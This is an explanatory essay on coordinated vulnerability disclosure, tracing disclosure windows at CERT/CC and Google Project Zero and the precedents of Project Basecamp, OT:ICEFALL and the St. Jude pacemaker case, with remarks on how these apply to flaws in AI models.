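# Disclosing security flaws in deployed AI models: the precedents from robots and industrial control systems

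## How coordinated disclosure works and what a disclosure window assumes

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling the company behind a product about a security flaw, allowing time for a fix, and then telling the public. The practice developed for ordinary software. Researchers have since applied it, with mixed results, to industrial controllers, pacemakers and robots, and most recently to AI models.

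Three parties take part in nearly every case. The finder is the person or organisation that discovers the flaw. The vendor is the company responsible for the product, which for an AI model means its developer. The users run the product and are the people an attacker would harm. Sometimes a coordinator passes reports between the finder and the vendor, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process to two questions. Anyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, and the case closes when there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

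### From private report to public advisory

On 10 August 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported five flaws in Oracle's VirtualBox, which runs one operating system inside another. Oracle released fixes on 15 September, 36 days later. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page gives few details beyond those dates, but the steps between report and fix vary little from case to case.

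The finder sends a technical description, often with a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that triggers the flaw. Project Zero also states its deadline in this first message. The vendor acknowledges the report, and its engineers then triage it by reproducing the fault, deciding whether it is a security problem, and judging how urgent it is. Many vendors judge urgency with a severity score, most often from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and estimates how much damage the flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it. The engineers then write and test a fix. A careful vendor lets the finder check the fix, because first attempts can fail. Project Zero has seen several patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. If a full fix has to wait, the vendor can offer a mitigation, such as a changed setting, that lowers the risk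 without removing the flaw.

Before publication, the flaw gets a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that a hospital's network team, an antivirus company and a government agency can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised bodies assign the numbers, including many large vendors, which can do so for flaws in their own products. The vendor then publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, the severity and the remedy, and usually credits the finder. Project Zero holds back its technical account for another 30 days to give users time to install the update.

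A finder who gets no answer, or who does not know whom to ask, can bring in a coordinator. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts first try to verify the report and may turn it down, for instance because the flaw is minor or they are short of staff. If they accept, they contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after they first try to reach it, so a vendor cannot delay publication by failing to reply. CERT/CC will also share a flaw before publication with others who can help to solve it, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero refuses requests for this kind of early sharing by default, because it has seen shared information leak and patches slow down.

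### Publishing at once, or never

Some researchers reject the private stage in favor of full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything to everyone at once. They point out that the finder cannot tell whether attackers already know about the flaw. If attackers do, private talks with the vendor keep it secret only from the victims, while publication lets users switch off the affected feature immediately and gives the vendor a strong reason to hurry. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) presented this argument alongside the one for private reporting and conceded that nobody had settled which policy kept users safer. One reader replied that only an administrator who hears of the flaw and can change a configuration without testing it first can act on such a warning. That seems right, and it limits the argument to users with expert staff.

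Permanent secrecy also has reasonable arguments behind it. A flaw that only the finder and the vendor know about harms nobody, and publishing it reveals it to people who would never have found it. Even a patch released without an explanation helps attackers, who take it apart to learn what it fixes. Secrecy looks most attractive when no fix is coming, or when the vendor knows every customer and can warn each one directly.

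Google's staff wrote in 2010 that attackers often rediscovered flaws with the same tools that honest researchers used, which undermines the premise that nobody else knows about a privately reported flaw. They also wrote that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs, sometimes for years. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds that without an orderly route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have no choice but to publish them to force a repair. A disclosure window, the time between the private report and publication, is a compromise that gives the vendor secrecy until a date it cannot change alone.

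### Where 45 and 90 days come from

The 45-day window is the older of the two. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told a security mailing list that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could publish sooner if attacks were under way, or later if the repair meant changing an established technical standard. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to carry out an attack. CERT/CC gives no calculation for the 45 days. In its current policy, which keeps the window, it says only that this is already "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and that a shorter one would not realistically help.

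Google arrived at 90 days less directly. Its researchers had worked for over a decade under an arrangement that let the vendor choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. In 2010 Google proposed 60 days as the upper limit for critical flaws. Project Zero later adopted 90, and Google (2015) extended that to the whole company as a "middle-of-the-road" choice, citing CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the 120 days of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. So custom had considerable influence on the figure. Google also had some data. Of the 154 Project Zero flaws that vendors had fixed by then, they had fixed 85% within 90 days, though that count leaves out the flaws still open.

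In answers first published in 2019 and updated in July 2025, Google Project Zero (2019) reported that 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule were fixed under deadline, and that it had published 95 without a patch. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years. These figures probably make the deadline look more effective than it is. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those from finders who set no deadline, and a lone researcher who sets the same 90 days but lacks Google's name may wait longer.

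Project Zero mostly describes such a deadline as an incentive for the vendor. In a September 2010 clarification, Google instead described its 60 days as the longest that users should go without enough information to protect themselves by disabling a service or restricting access to it. A deadline can serve one of these purposes without the other. It may push a vendor that is able to repair the flaw but do nothing for users who have no way to protect themselves, or it may give users a useful warning about a flaw that won't be fixed however much pressure the vendor is under.

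Most policies allow exceptions. Project Zero gives vendors 14 extra days if they commit to a release within that time, and cuts the window to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The 90-day norm is also being replaced by shorter windows. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The AI developer Anthropic, whose Claude models find flaws in other people's software, is replacing its own 90-day window. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports made from 1 January 2027 will have a window of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic is making the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime, according to *Anthropic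 vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

### What five agencies from four countries ask of vendors

Finders wrote most of these rules. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, published on 15 July 2026, gives advice to vendors. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), Japan's national coordinator JPCERT/CC, and the Dutch and British national cyber security centres.

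The agencies want every vendor to publish a disclosure policy that tells outsiders where to send a report, which tests they may run and what to expect in return. They recommend a wide scope, because attackers won't limit themselves to the systems a policy covers, but the policy should ban harmful acts such as deleting data or knocking a service offline. It should also contain a "safe harbor", a promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to sue over it. Vendors should acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and keep the finder informed. They should release the remedy on time, even between scheduled product updates, and look for other flaws of the same kind.

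The agencies tell vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, which are repairs shipped without mentioning the flaw. They also recommend publishing advisories on a web page that requires no login and assigning CVE numbers to flaws that the vendor's own staff discover. The CVE recommendation matters for AI developers, who find many of their models' flaws themselves. The one broad exception is software made for governments, where the agencies prefer non-public disclosure.

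The agencies' guidance does not specify a number of days. A vendor may set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation, but the agencies warn that a long silence does not necessarily lower the risk and that each added participant makes a leak more likely. The guidance is only advice, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the Union to have a disclosure policy, and a US directive requires the same of federal civilian agencies. The guidance also defines a vulnerability as a weakness in "software, hardware, or configuration", which leaves some doubt about whether this covers flaws that a model has learned.

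### What a window takes for granted

*Designing Vultron*, a CERT/CC report (Householder, 2022), follows a case through six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix becomes ready, users deploy it, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks are observed. Whether a disclosure window works depends on the order of these events. The finder stays quiet in the hope that the fix will be ready, and that users will deploy it soon afterwards, before anyone attacks.

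A disclosure window assumes that one vendor can act. CERT/CC had no such vendor when it published a note on machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, is vulnerable to inputs crafted to make it answer wrongly. CERT/CC could have written to the inventors of the method, but they had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem because products share components. Householder found that so many cases now involve several vendors that he stopped treating the two-party case as the standard one.

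The vendor must also be able to reproduce the flaw. With conventional code, this usually just takes patience. When Claude found a flaw in the Firefox browser, one Anthropic researcher confirmed it on a separate machine with the latest release, and two more repeated the check. Anthropic then reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a proposed patch. Repeating the same check later shows whether the patch works. If a fault appears in only one attempt in twenty, the vendor can more easily doubt the report, and neither side can easily tell whether a patch fixed the fault or the fault just didn't appear during testing.

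A disclosure window also assumes that someone can build the fix before it closes. Project Zero's 95.5% is the best evidence that vendors of conventional software usually can. Even Google sometimes misses the deadline, though. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed six flaws that were past the deadline and still open, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones. Volunteer projects have more difficulty. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports may have been recent, so that share isn't a failure rate, but it suggests that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Some flaws take longer to fix for technical reasons. Project Zero held back Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, for 216 days. A product that is insecure by design may have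 no error to correct, because its intended functions themselves give an attacker control.

A fix protects a machine only once it is installed there. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, pointed out that the maker of a chip driver may repair it promptly while the phone companies that use the driver take far longer to pass the repair on, a delay that vendors' own figures tend not to show. Project Zero's tracker has a column for the first user device known to be protected, and for most of the repaired flaws the entry is "Unknown". Installation also depends heavily on the type of product. CERT/CC notes that the operator of an online service can often update most customers quickly, whereas a flaw in an embedded device may require new firmware or a physical replacement, and may never be repaired.

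Finally, a disclosure window assumes that attackers don't already know about the flaw. This is the hardest condition to check, because a careful attacker leaves few traces. Project Zero says it cannot measure how often attackers already know about the flaws it reports, but that it happens regularly enough to plan for. It also argues that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers little, because its reports typically describe one part of an exploit chain and building the rest takes skill. This argument is persuasive for the memory errors that make up much of its caseload, but weaker for design and logic flaws that need little further work to exploit. Project Zero itself says these are among the flaws that opportunistic attackers wait for.

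Several of these conditions are harder to meet for AI models. A programmer can fix conventional software by changing the faulty line, but a language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training rather than written by a programmer, so there is usually no faulty line to find. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once because it runs on the developer's servers. But anyone can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall existing copies, and the people who have them may never install the new one.

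## Industrial controllers, from public exploits in 2012 to coordinated reports in 2022

An industrial controller is a rugged computer that runs machinery. It reads sensors such as pressure gauges, follows a stored program to set valves, motors or circuit breakers, and then repeats the cycle. The best-known type is the programmable logic controller, or PLC. Operators watch the process on screens elsewhere in the plant, and engineers load new control programs onto the controller, usually over the plant's network.

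Plant owners expect a controller to last about as long as the machinery around it. Dale Peterson, founder of the security firm Digital Bond, said on an R Street Institute podcast that for a long time owners installed these systems and then left them untouched for decades. Vendors also keep selling old designs. In 2012 General Electric (GE) was still selling the D20ME, a controller common in critical infrastructure, with a processor from 1987 and an operating system that had reached the end of its life in 1999. In Industrial Cyber's *OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities raise few eyebrows, though OT cybersecurity defenses must be bolstered*, Richard Robinson of the security firm Cynalytica pointed out that most such products date from before the internet. They ran on isolated sites, so their designers saw no need to make them check who was sending a command.

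Patching a controller takes far more work than patching an office computer. *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023) explains that the equipment maker and the firm that integrated the plant's systems first have to test and approve the vendor's patch. The owner then backs up the old firmware, settings and control program in case the patch fails, and checks whether other devices need upgrading to stay compatible. Patching backlogs can last years. Installing new firmware generally requires a restart, during which the process has to stop or run without its controller, so owners tend to wait for planned maintenance. Robert M. Lee, of the industrial security firm Dragos, wrote in 2017 that owners can need two to three years to get and apply a patch after a flaw becomes public, and CERT/CC's 45 days cover only the vendor's share of that time.

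### Project Basecamp

In 2011 researchers found serious weaknesses in a Siemens controller, and some people in the industry said it was unfair to single out Siemens because every vendor's devices had similar problems. In *PLC Security*, Peterson announced Project Basecamp to test that claim. Six volunteers, two of them anonymous, examined seven devices from GE, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and three other vendors. One device broke permanently early in the tests. Peterson reported that the team found backdoors, poorly protected passwords, memory errors and ways to replace the firmware or the control program in the other six.

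Reid Wightman, who led the team, presented the results on 19 January 2012 at S4, Digital Bond's conference. (Some later accounts, including one by Peterson, date the presentation to 2013.) The team had not given advance notice to the vendors or to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems. Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned Peterson about that decision at the conference, according to Threatpost's *More from Basecamp*.

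The team also released working exploits. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced the first of them the same day. Metasploit is a free collection of exploits that people can run without understanding the underlying flaw. Digital Bond also helped produce plug-ins for a commercial scanner so that owners could check their own plants for the weaknesses. ICS-CERT's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* warned that the release made attacks more likely and put them within reach of less skilled people. The agency had no patches to offer, and advised owners to keep controllers off the internet and behind firewalls.

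Peterson hoped for what he called a "Firesheep moment". Firesheep was a 2010 browser extension that let anyone in a coffee shop take over other customers' Facebook or Twitter sessions. Researchers had disclosed the underlying weakness more than two years earlier, with little effect. After Firesheep, users complained so loudly that encrypted connections became an option and, within months, the default. Peterson wanted engineers to be able to demonstrate an attack to the executives who ran power and water companies, who would then demand secure controllers and pay for them. This would put public pressure on vendors through their customers. In *Project Basecamp*, Peterson (2012) denied that he was trying to shame vendors, since he didn't expect shame to change anything. He had reason to think that quieter methods had failed, because GE had admitted in a 2010 service bulletin that it would not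 address the D20's security problems.

The comparison with Firesheep was imperfect, though, because a website can switch on encryption for all its users at once, while a utility has to buy new controllers and stop the process to install them. The outcry didn't come, and Peterson complained in *What Should You Do … Part 4* that people were furious about the disclosure but hardly angry about the controllers. Digital Bond kept releasing exploits, and Dark Reading's *Project Basecamp Releases New Metasploit Exploit Modules* (2012) describes three more from that April. One imitated Stuxnet, the malware that had loaded rogue programs onto controllers. Krebs (2012) reported that by October some vendors were saying they would fix certain flaws only in future generations of hardware.

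*Project Basecamp* (2012), a sceptical post on the blog Control System Security, described a debate about making controllers authenticate the people and machines that send them commands. The equipment's users resisted this more than its vendors did, which was the most awkward fact for Peterson's plan.

### What changed in ten years

About four years after Basecamp, Peterson reported that several of the vendors whose devices the team had tested were adding signed firmware and secure boot, which let a controller check that its software comes from the vendor. Some were also adding protocols that verify who sent a command. He acknowledged that people still disagreed about whether Basecamp had helped, done harm or made no difference.

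In 2022 the security company Forescout re-examined the security of industrial controllers. In SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall*, Forescout's head of security research, Daniel dos Santos, said "not much" had changed since Basecamp. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) report the findings in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*. They inspected 45 product families in use at large companies and public bodies, and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every one. Only 51% of the devices had any authentication for firmware updates, and 78% had no cryptographic signing of firmware. None of the systems signed their control programs.

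Both accounts can be true, because vendors may have improved their new models while the old ones stayed in service, and in some cases in production. The two projects also tested largely different companies (only Schneider Electric appears under the same name in both), so the comparison is better evidence about the industry than about the vendors Basecamp tested. Basecamp clearly didn't get insecure controllers replaced quickly. It's hard to know whether it sped up their slow replacement, since vendors also had several real attacks to learn from in those years.

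Reporting flaws privately had become easier, at least with the larger vendors. Claroty, another industrial security company, wrote in 2020 that some of them answered promptly and kept finders informed. With others, it could take months of messages to product support, sales and the chief executive to find someone who would accept a report, and several vendors at first mistook a private report for blackmail. Yet vendors depended heavily on outsiders, who had found more than 70% of the industrial flaws published in the first half of 2020.

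### OT:ICEFALL

Forescout named its project OT:ICEFALL, after the next stop above base camp on the route up Everest. "OT" stands for operational technology, meaning equipment that controls physical processes. Forescout notified vendors on 10 March 2022 and published 56 vulnerabilities in products from 10 vendors on 21 June, 103 days later. According to Forescout, 38% of the vulnerabilities let attackers obtain credentials, 21% let them alter firmware and 14% let them run their own code. Forescout worked through CISA's disclosure process, and the day after publication CISA (2022) issued a notice pointing to its own advisories, with basic mitigations.

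Forescout released no exploits and no technical details of the individual flaws. Its reason, quoted by Tenable, was that many of the flaws would "remain unpatched in production environments for a significant amount of time". Peterson had faced the same slow patching but concluded that only a shock would speed it up.

Vendors still disputed some findings during coordinated disclosure. When they did, Wetzels and colleagues asked for their reasons and reconsidered. The researchers accepted the vendor's view in fewer than five cases. In more than ten, the two sides could not agree and the researchers published anyway. Most of those disputes involved just two vendors. Motorola never replied, so CISA handled that disclosure alone. A coordinator was clearly useful in that case, but Wetzels and colleagues also saw several cases in which CISA and the vendors held back their advisories until Forescout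 went public. Some of these advisories had been delayed for months by small disagreements over a severity score or the wording of a mitigation.

The figures in the concluding report fit that complaint. None of the vendors notified in March published an advisory before 21 June, and three published theirs that day. On average, advisories came 178 days after the first notice, which was 75 days after Forescout's publication. Without two late ones from Schneider Electric, at 306 and 425 days, the average would be about 136 days. But the average also leaves out an Emerson product that still had no advisory. Advisories didn't always come with a patch. Schneider published its first advisory 83 days before the patch for one of its controllers.

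By June 2023 the count had reached 61 vulnerabilities across 13 vendors, and Wetzels and Hassanien had become as concerned about the patches as about the flaws. Vendors often test a patch against the finder's proof of concept, so the patch may block only that demonstration and leave the underlying fault in place. One Emerson controller family originally sent passwords unprotected. Emerson replaced the scheme twice, and both replacements were broken. It did not announce the second replacement, so owners were not told that the first was unsafe. Since attackers study patches, an incomplete patch can be worse than none if owners believe it protects them. Certification did little to reveal these problems, since 74% of the affected product families had some kind of security certificate.

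### How often attackers use public exploits

Basecamp's critics feared that publishing exploits would help attackers. The best evidence on this is *Examining ICS/OT Exploits*, in which Jacob Baines of Dragos analysed industrial flaws published between 2010 and April 2021. Of more than 3,000 flaws with CVE numbers, over 400 had a public exploit. Almost 250 people wrote nearly 600 exploits in all. Just under half of the exploits came from authors who listed a company or university affiliation, and staff of three security companies, Rapid7, Talos and Tenable, wrote half of those. In 2011, one researcher, Luigi Auriemma, had a part in about 90% of the year's industrial exploits.

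The exploit typically appeared at about the same time as the first advisory, because many people who find flaws publish their own exploits. When Baines excluded those exploits, the median delay was 24 days. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* also gives a median of 24 days for 2025. If someone does publish an exploit, even 24 days after the advisory, an owner who needs two years to patch will be exposed to it for most of that time. Usually nobody does, and in 2020 only 8% of newly published industrial flaws had a public exploit, down from 18% the year before. This may be because more finders were selling their flaws to the Zero Day Initiative, which restricts what they may publish.

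Baines knew of attacks that used 54 of the flaws, which he puts at just under 10%. That seems to be a share of the exploits, and the share of flaws with exploits would be higher, perhaps 13%. He considers 10% a minimum because few plants monitor the part of the network nearest the controllers closely enough to notice an attack there.

The data have other limits. They cover remote-access products and some Windows flaws as well as controllers. Most of the known attacks hit systems above the controllers in the plant's hierarchy. Authors reported their own affiliations, and the publication dates come from a US government database that can lag by days. The figures can't show whether publication caused an attack, since a capable attacker may write an exploit without help. They do suggest that the critics' fear was reasonable, but that most public exploits, as far as anyone can tell, go unused.

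### Do single bugs matter when the design is insecure?

Peterson thought attackers hardly needed the exploits. He calls a controller insecure by design when its vendor has deliberately included documented features that let an attacker disrupt or take over the process it controls (Peterson, 2013). Some controllers, for example, accept a stop command or a new control program from anyone who can reach them over the network. His definition excludes coding errors and poor testing, though these are also real problems.

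If a controller is insecure in this sense, most individual bugs in it matter little. Even after a vendor repairs a fault in the device's web page, an attacker can bypass the page and send the stop command. Peterson (2011) had already warned in *Insecure By Design* that obsessing over each vulnerability would bring little progress, though he wanted researchers to keep looking.

The record of real attacks mostly supports him. Forescout lists four pieces of industrial malware that abused built-in functions: Industroyer, Triton, Industroyer2 and Incontroller. But the Industroyer attack of December 2016 also used an ordinary bug, which could disable a protective device in an electrical substation until someone restarted it.

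Wetzels and Hassanien use a similar example to show where Peterson's argument fails. Suppose that anyone on the substation's network can already open and close the circuit breakers through an unprotected protocol. A bug that lets an attacker do the same through a web page adds almost nothing. A bug that destroys the device's firmware is far more serious, because even after removing the attacker, the defenders can't close the breakers from the control room. They have to send people to do it by hand and perhaps replace the device, so the outage lasts much longer. A bug therefore matters when it allows something worse than the built-in functions already do. This seems a better rule than patching everything or, as some plant owners do, dismissing patches as futile.

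Forescout also argues that design flaws themselves should have CVE numbers. Knowing only that a controller is insecure doesn't help its owner much. The owner needs to know which function is unprotected and what an attacker could do with it. Flaws without a number also tend to be left off the lists owners use to plan their work, so minor bugs with numbers get attention first. But Yokogawa declined to assign a number for unsigned firmware in one of its controller lines, and Emerson issued no advisories for five reported problems that it did not consider vulnerabilities.

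CVE numbers can also link the same flaw across vendors, if someone keeps them up to date. Controllers from many companies include ProConOS, a runtime that executes the control program. A 2014 CVE for a flaw in ProConOS listed only the runtime's maker, Phoenix Contact. Two years later, the same flaw received a second CVE number for a Yokogawa controller, with no mention of the first. According to Wetzels and colleagues, owners of other affected brands probably never heard of the flaw.

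Forescout's proposal largely answers Peterson's complaint, because it puts the insecure functions on the same list as the bugs. His warning about obsession still applies to how people use the list. According to Dragos' *Launched*, the announcement of its review of 2025, 3% of vulnerabilities needed immediate action and 27% did not justify any repair. The rest could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protective measures. Dragos also judged a quarter of the published severity scores wrong, so an owner who worked down the list from the highest score would often fix the wrong flaws first.

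### When no patch will come

Vendors told Forescout's researchers that announcing a flaw without a patch increases the risk. Wetzels and colleagues replied that the flaw remains in the product, and the risk remains in the owner's network, whether or not anyone announces it. That reply is inadequate for a hidden bug. Lee argued that in most cases attackers do not already know about it, and owners may need years to act on an announcement. The reply is much stronger for insecure design, where silence mainly keeps the flaw from owners, because the dangerous function may be in the manual. Even without a manual, Forescout's team needed only one day to two weeks of work to understand a simple proprietary protocol, although complex systems took five to six person-months.

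Owners who know about a flaw can act without a patch. They can separate the controller from the office network and the internet, allow only named engineering workstations to connect to it, and watch the traffic for commands that nobody should be sending. They can also ask for a better design when they next buy equipment. Small operators may need someone to send them the warning. WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Cybersecurity* passed the ICEFALL findings on to water utilities the day they were published.

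None of these measures requires a public exploit. If a vendor refused to act, Lee wanted the finder to ask plant owners whether the flaw really endangered them, then go to a coordinator and help develop ways to detect an attack. He accepted publicity once an advisory was out, but opposed demonstration malware altogether. Basecamp's exploits offered a demonstration that an executive could watch, which an advisory can't do, but too few customers responded to show that this was worth the added risk.

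Holding back the details of a flaw doesn't protect owners indefinitely. The substation bug used in the 2016 attack became public in July 2015 without technical details. By May 2016, a 17-year-old had used it against a model substation at a hacking contest in Moscow. The real attack came about seven months later. The time before the attack helped only those owners who used it to isolate the device or install a patch.

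In 2025, about a quarter of advisories still offered neither a patch nor a mitigation, and Dragos had to supply alternative mitigations for 52%. When no patch is coming, as with model flaws that have no complete fix, a disclosure window can only give the vendor time to prepare a mitigation and a warning. The delay can be harmful if attackers already know about the flaw. In several incidents, Dragos reported flaws that attackers were using, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while the attacks continued elsewhere.

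## Pacemakers and a flaw announced through a short seller in 2016

With Project Basecamp, Peterson tried to pressure vendors through their customers. In 2016 the security firm MedSec tried to use shareholders to pressure St. Jude Medical, a US company whose heart implants were inside hundreds of thousands of people.

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to keep the heart beating at the right rate. An implantable defibrillator can also deliver a much stronger shock to stop a dangerous rhythm. Doctors adjust both by radio, using a machine called a programmer that stays in the clinic. St. Jude's patients also had a bedside transmitter, the Merlin@home, which collected data from the implant and sent it to their doctors.

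These implants are hard to secure because a doctor in an emergency room may need to take control of one immediately, without a password. In *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that many manufacturers instead require someone to hold a device within inches of the patient's chest before the implant will accept risky commands. St. Jude's implants had no such requirement, so an altered bedside transmitter several feet away could send commands that only a clinic's programming device should send.

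### The deal and the report of August 2016

MedSec had tested implants from several large manufacturers and at first planned to report its findings privately, but it changed its mind about St. Jude. About three months before the flaws became public, according to *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*, it approached Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Muddy Waters licensed research from MedSec, hired it as a consultant and agreed to pay it an amount that depended on the profits.

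Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016 without warning St. Jude. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* reproduces the opening, which describes one attack that made an implant malfunction and another that drained its battery, but leaves out the technical details. Muddy Waters wrote that it knew of no imminent threat to patients. It also saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would have to recall products that brought in 46% of its 2015 revenue, and estimated that repairs would take at least two years. A cardiologist on MedSec's board was advising his own patients to unplug their transmitters. When the report came out, MedSec gave the technical details to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and to the Department of Homeland Security.

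St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day, according to Pressman (2016), in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*. They closed nearly 5% down. Newmarker (2016), in *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*, describes a further drop the next day that reversed once the company issued a longer denial. By 6 September the shares were about 4% below where they had been before the report.

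### The dispute over whether the flaws were real

St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" in a statement printed by MPO (2016), and said it would have preferred to review a detailed account first. It also objected that MedSec had tested old devices with unpatched software. University of Michigan researchers then reviewed the report and concluded that it did not prove the flaws existed. They were criticizing the published evidence, which was thin partly because Muddy Waters had withheld the details.

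On 7 September St. Jude sued both firms and three of their principals in Minnesota. It sought the profits from the short sale and punitive damages for defamation, according to Courthouse News. Patients had sued St. Jude the day after the report appeared, Courthouse News also reported. The defendants claimed First Amendment protection and hired the security consultancy Bishop Fox to check MedSec's work.

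Livitt (2016), *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt*, is the court filing that presents Bishop Fox's findings. His team, which included Green, reproduced many of the attacks and found the two firms' security claims "by and large, accurate". MedSec ran one of its demonstrations on a transmitter that it said it had updated two days earlier, which weakens St. Jude's point about old software. However, the defendants paid for this opinion, and the team used MedSec's devices and instructions and did no research of its own. Muddy Waters had given the radio range as roughly 50 feet. Livitt measured 10 feet and calculated that about 45 would be possible with added antennas. Green also stressed that nobody had shown a way to take over patients' transmitters through the internet, so an attack on thousands of people at once remained hypothetical.

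On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that someone could use an altered transmitter to reprogram an implant, which could drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. St. Jude released new transmitter software the same day. The government formally published the flaw only once this repair was available (Abdollah and Perrone, 2017, *US warns of unusual cybersecurity flaw in heart devices*). The authorities had in effect followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure, but the accusation had already been public for 137 days. During that time, patients had to decide whether to believe a company defending its products or an investor betting against it.

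Justine Bone, MedSec's chief executive, said the new software dealt with a weakness in the transmitter's connection to St. Jude's network, which had not been her firm's main concern, and that the implants would still accept commands without properly checking who had sent them. Abbott Laboratories, which had just bought St. Jude, released a firmware update for the pacemakers on 29 August 2017 and one for the defibrillators in April 2018. It settled the lawsuit shortly before the second update, so the court never decided whether the short sale was lawful.

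### Whether a patient should take the update

The pacemaker update applied to 465,000 devices in the United States. The FDA classed it as a recall, and Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) quotes an expert who called it the first cybersecurity recall of an implanted device. Clinics installed the update without removing the pacemaker. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute.

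The update itself could go wrong. The FDA's safety communication, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, gives failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers.

| What could go wrong | Rate | Roughly one in | Expected cases if every US patient updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old firmware reloads because the update is incomplete | 0.161% | 620 | 749 |
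| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 4,300 | 107 |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | 33,000 | 14 |

The first two failures are usually manageable, since a doctor can try again or re-enter the settings, which the FDA advised clinics to print or save beforehand. The main risk is the 1 in 33,000 chance of losing the pacemaker. If an attack would be equally bad, the update is worth taking only if an attack during the rest of the pacemaker's life is more likely than that.

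Nobody knew that second number, though the FDA had no reports of harm from the flaw. When an event has not happened in a large group, statisticians often estimate a rough upper limit on its rate by dividing three by the size of the group, which here gives about 1 in 155,000. By that estimate, the update was several times more dangerous than the flaw. But the rule is meant for random failures, and an attacker chooses the victim and the moment. A past attack could also have looked like an ordinary device fault, and a published exploit could have suddenly raised the risk for everyone.

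CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that an attacker would need to be nearby and highly skilled, and that no exploit code was public. By withholding the details, MedSec therefore gave patients time to wait.

The answer also depends on the patient. If the update failed, someone whose heart usually manages without the pacemaker would probably need an operation to replace it. Someone who depends on it for every beat could die if it stopped, so the FDA suggested updating these patients' pacemakers where staff had temporary pacing and a replacement ready. A patient whose pacemaker was nearly due for replacement had little to gain, because new ones came with the update installed. A politician with enemies had more reason than most people to accept the risk. The FDA advised patients to discuss the choice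 at their next regular visit instead of telling everyone to update, which seems right given how little anyone knew about the chance of an attack.

Only 24% of active implants had the new firmware, according to 2020 figures cited by Qian, Channels and colleagues in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*. The update left 9 of 220,500 pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 defibrillators permanently stuck in backup mode, and surgeons had to replace them. That is about 1 in 24,500 for each type, fairly close to the FDA's estimate for complete failure.

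Qian and colleagues also describe a danger that the FDA's figures did not cover. Nearly all the transmitters in use had received the January 2017 software automatically, including those of patients whose implants still had old firmware. With the new software, a transmitter could connect and disconnect repeatedly in a short period. Old defibrillator firmware treated this as a possible attack and switched the implant to backup mode, which delivered shocks at a lower heart rate than the doctor had chosen. One 56-year-old woman received several painful shocks at home, most likely for a rhythm that did not need them. Her doctors restored her settings and installed the update.

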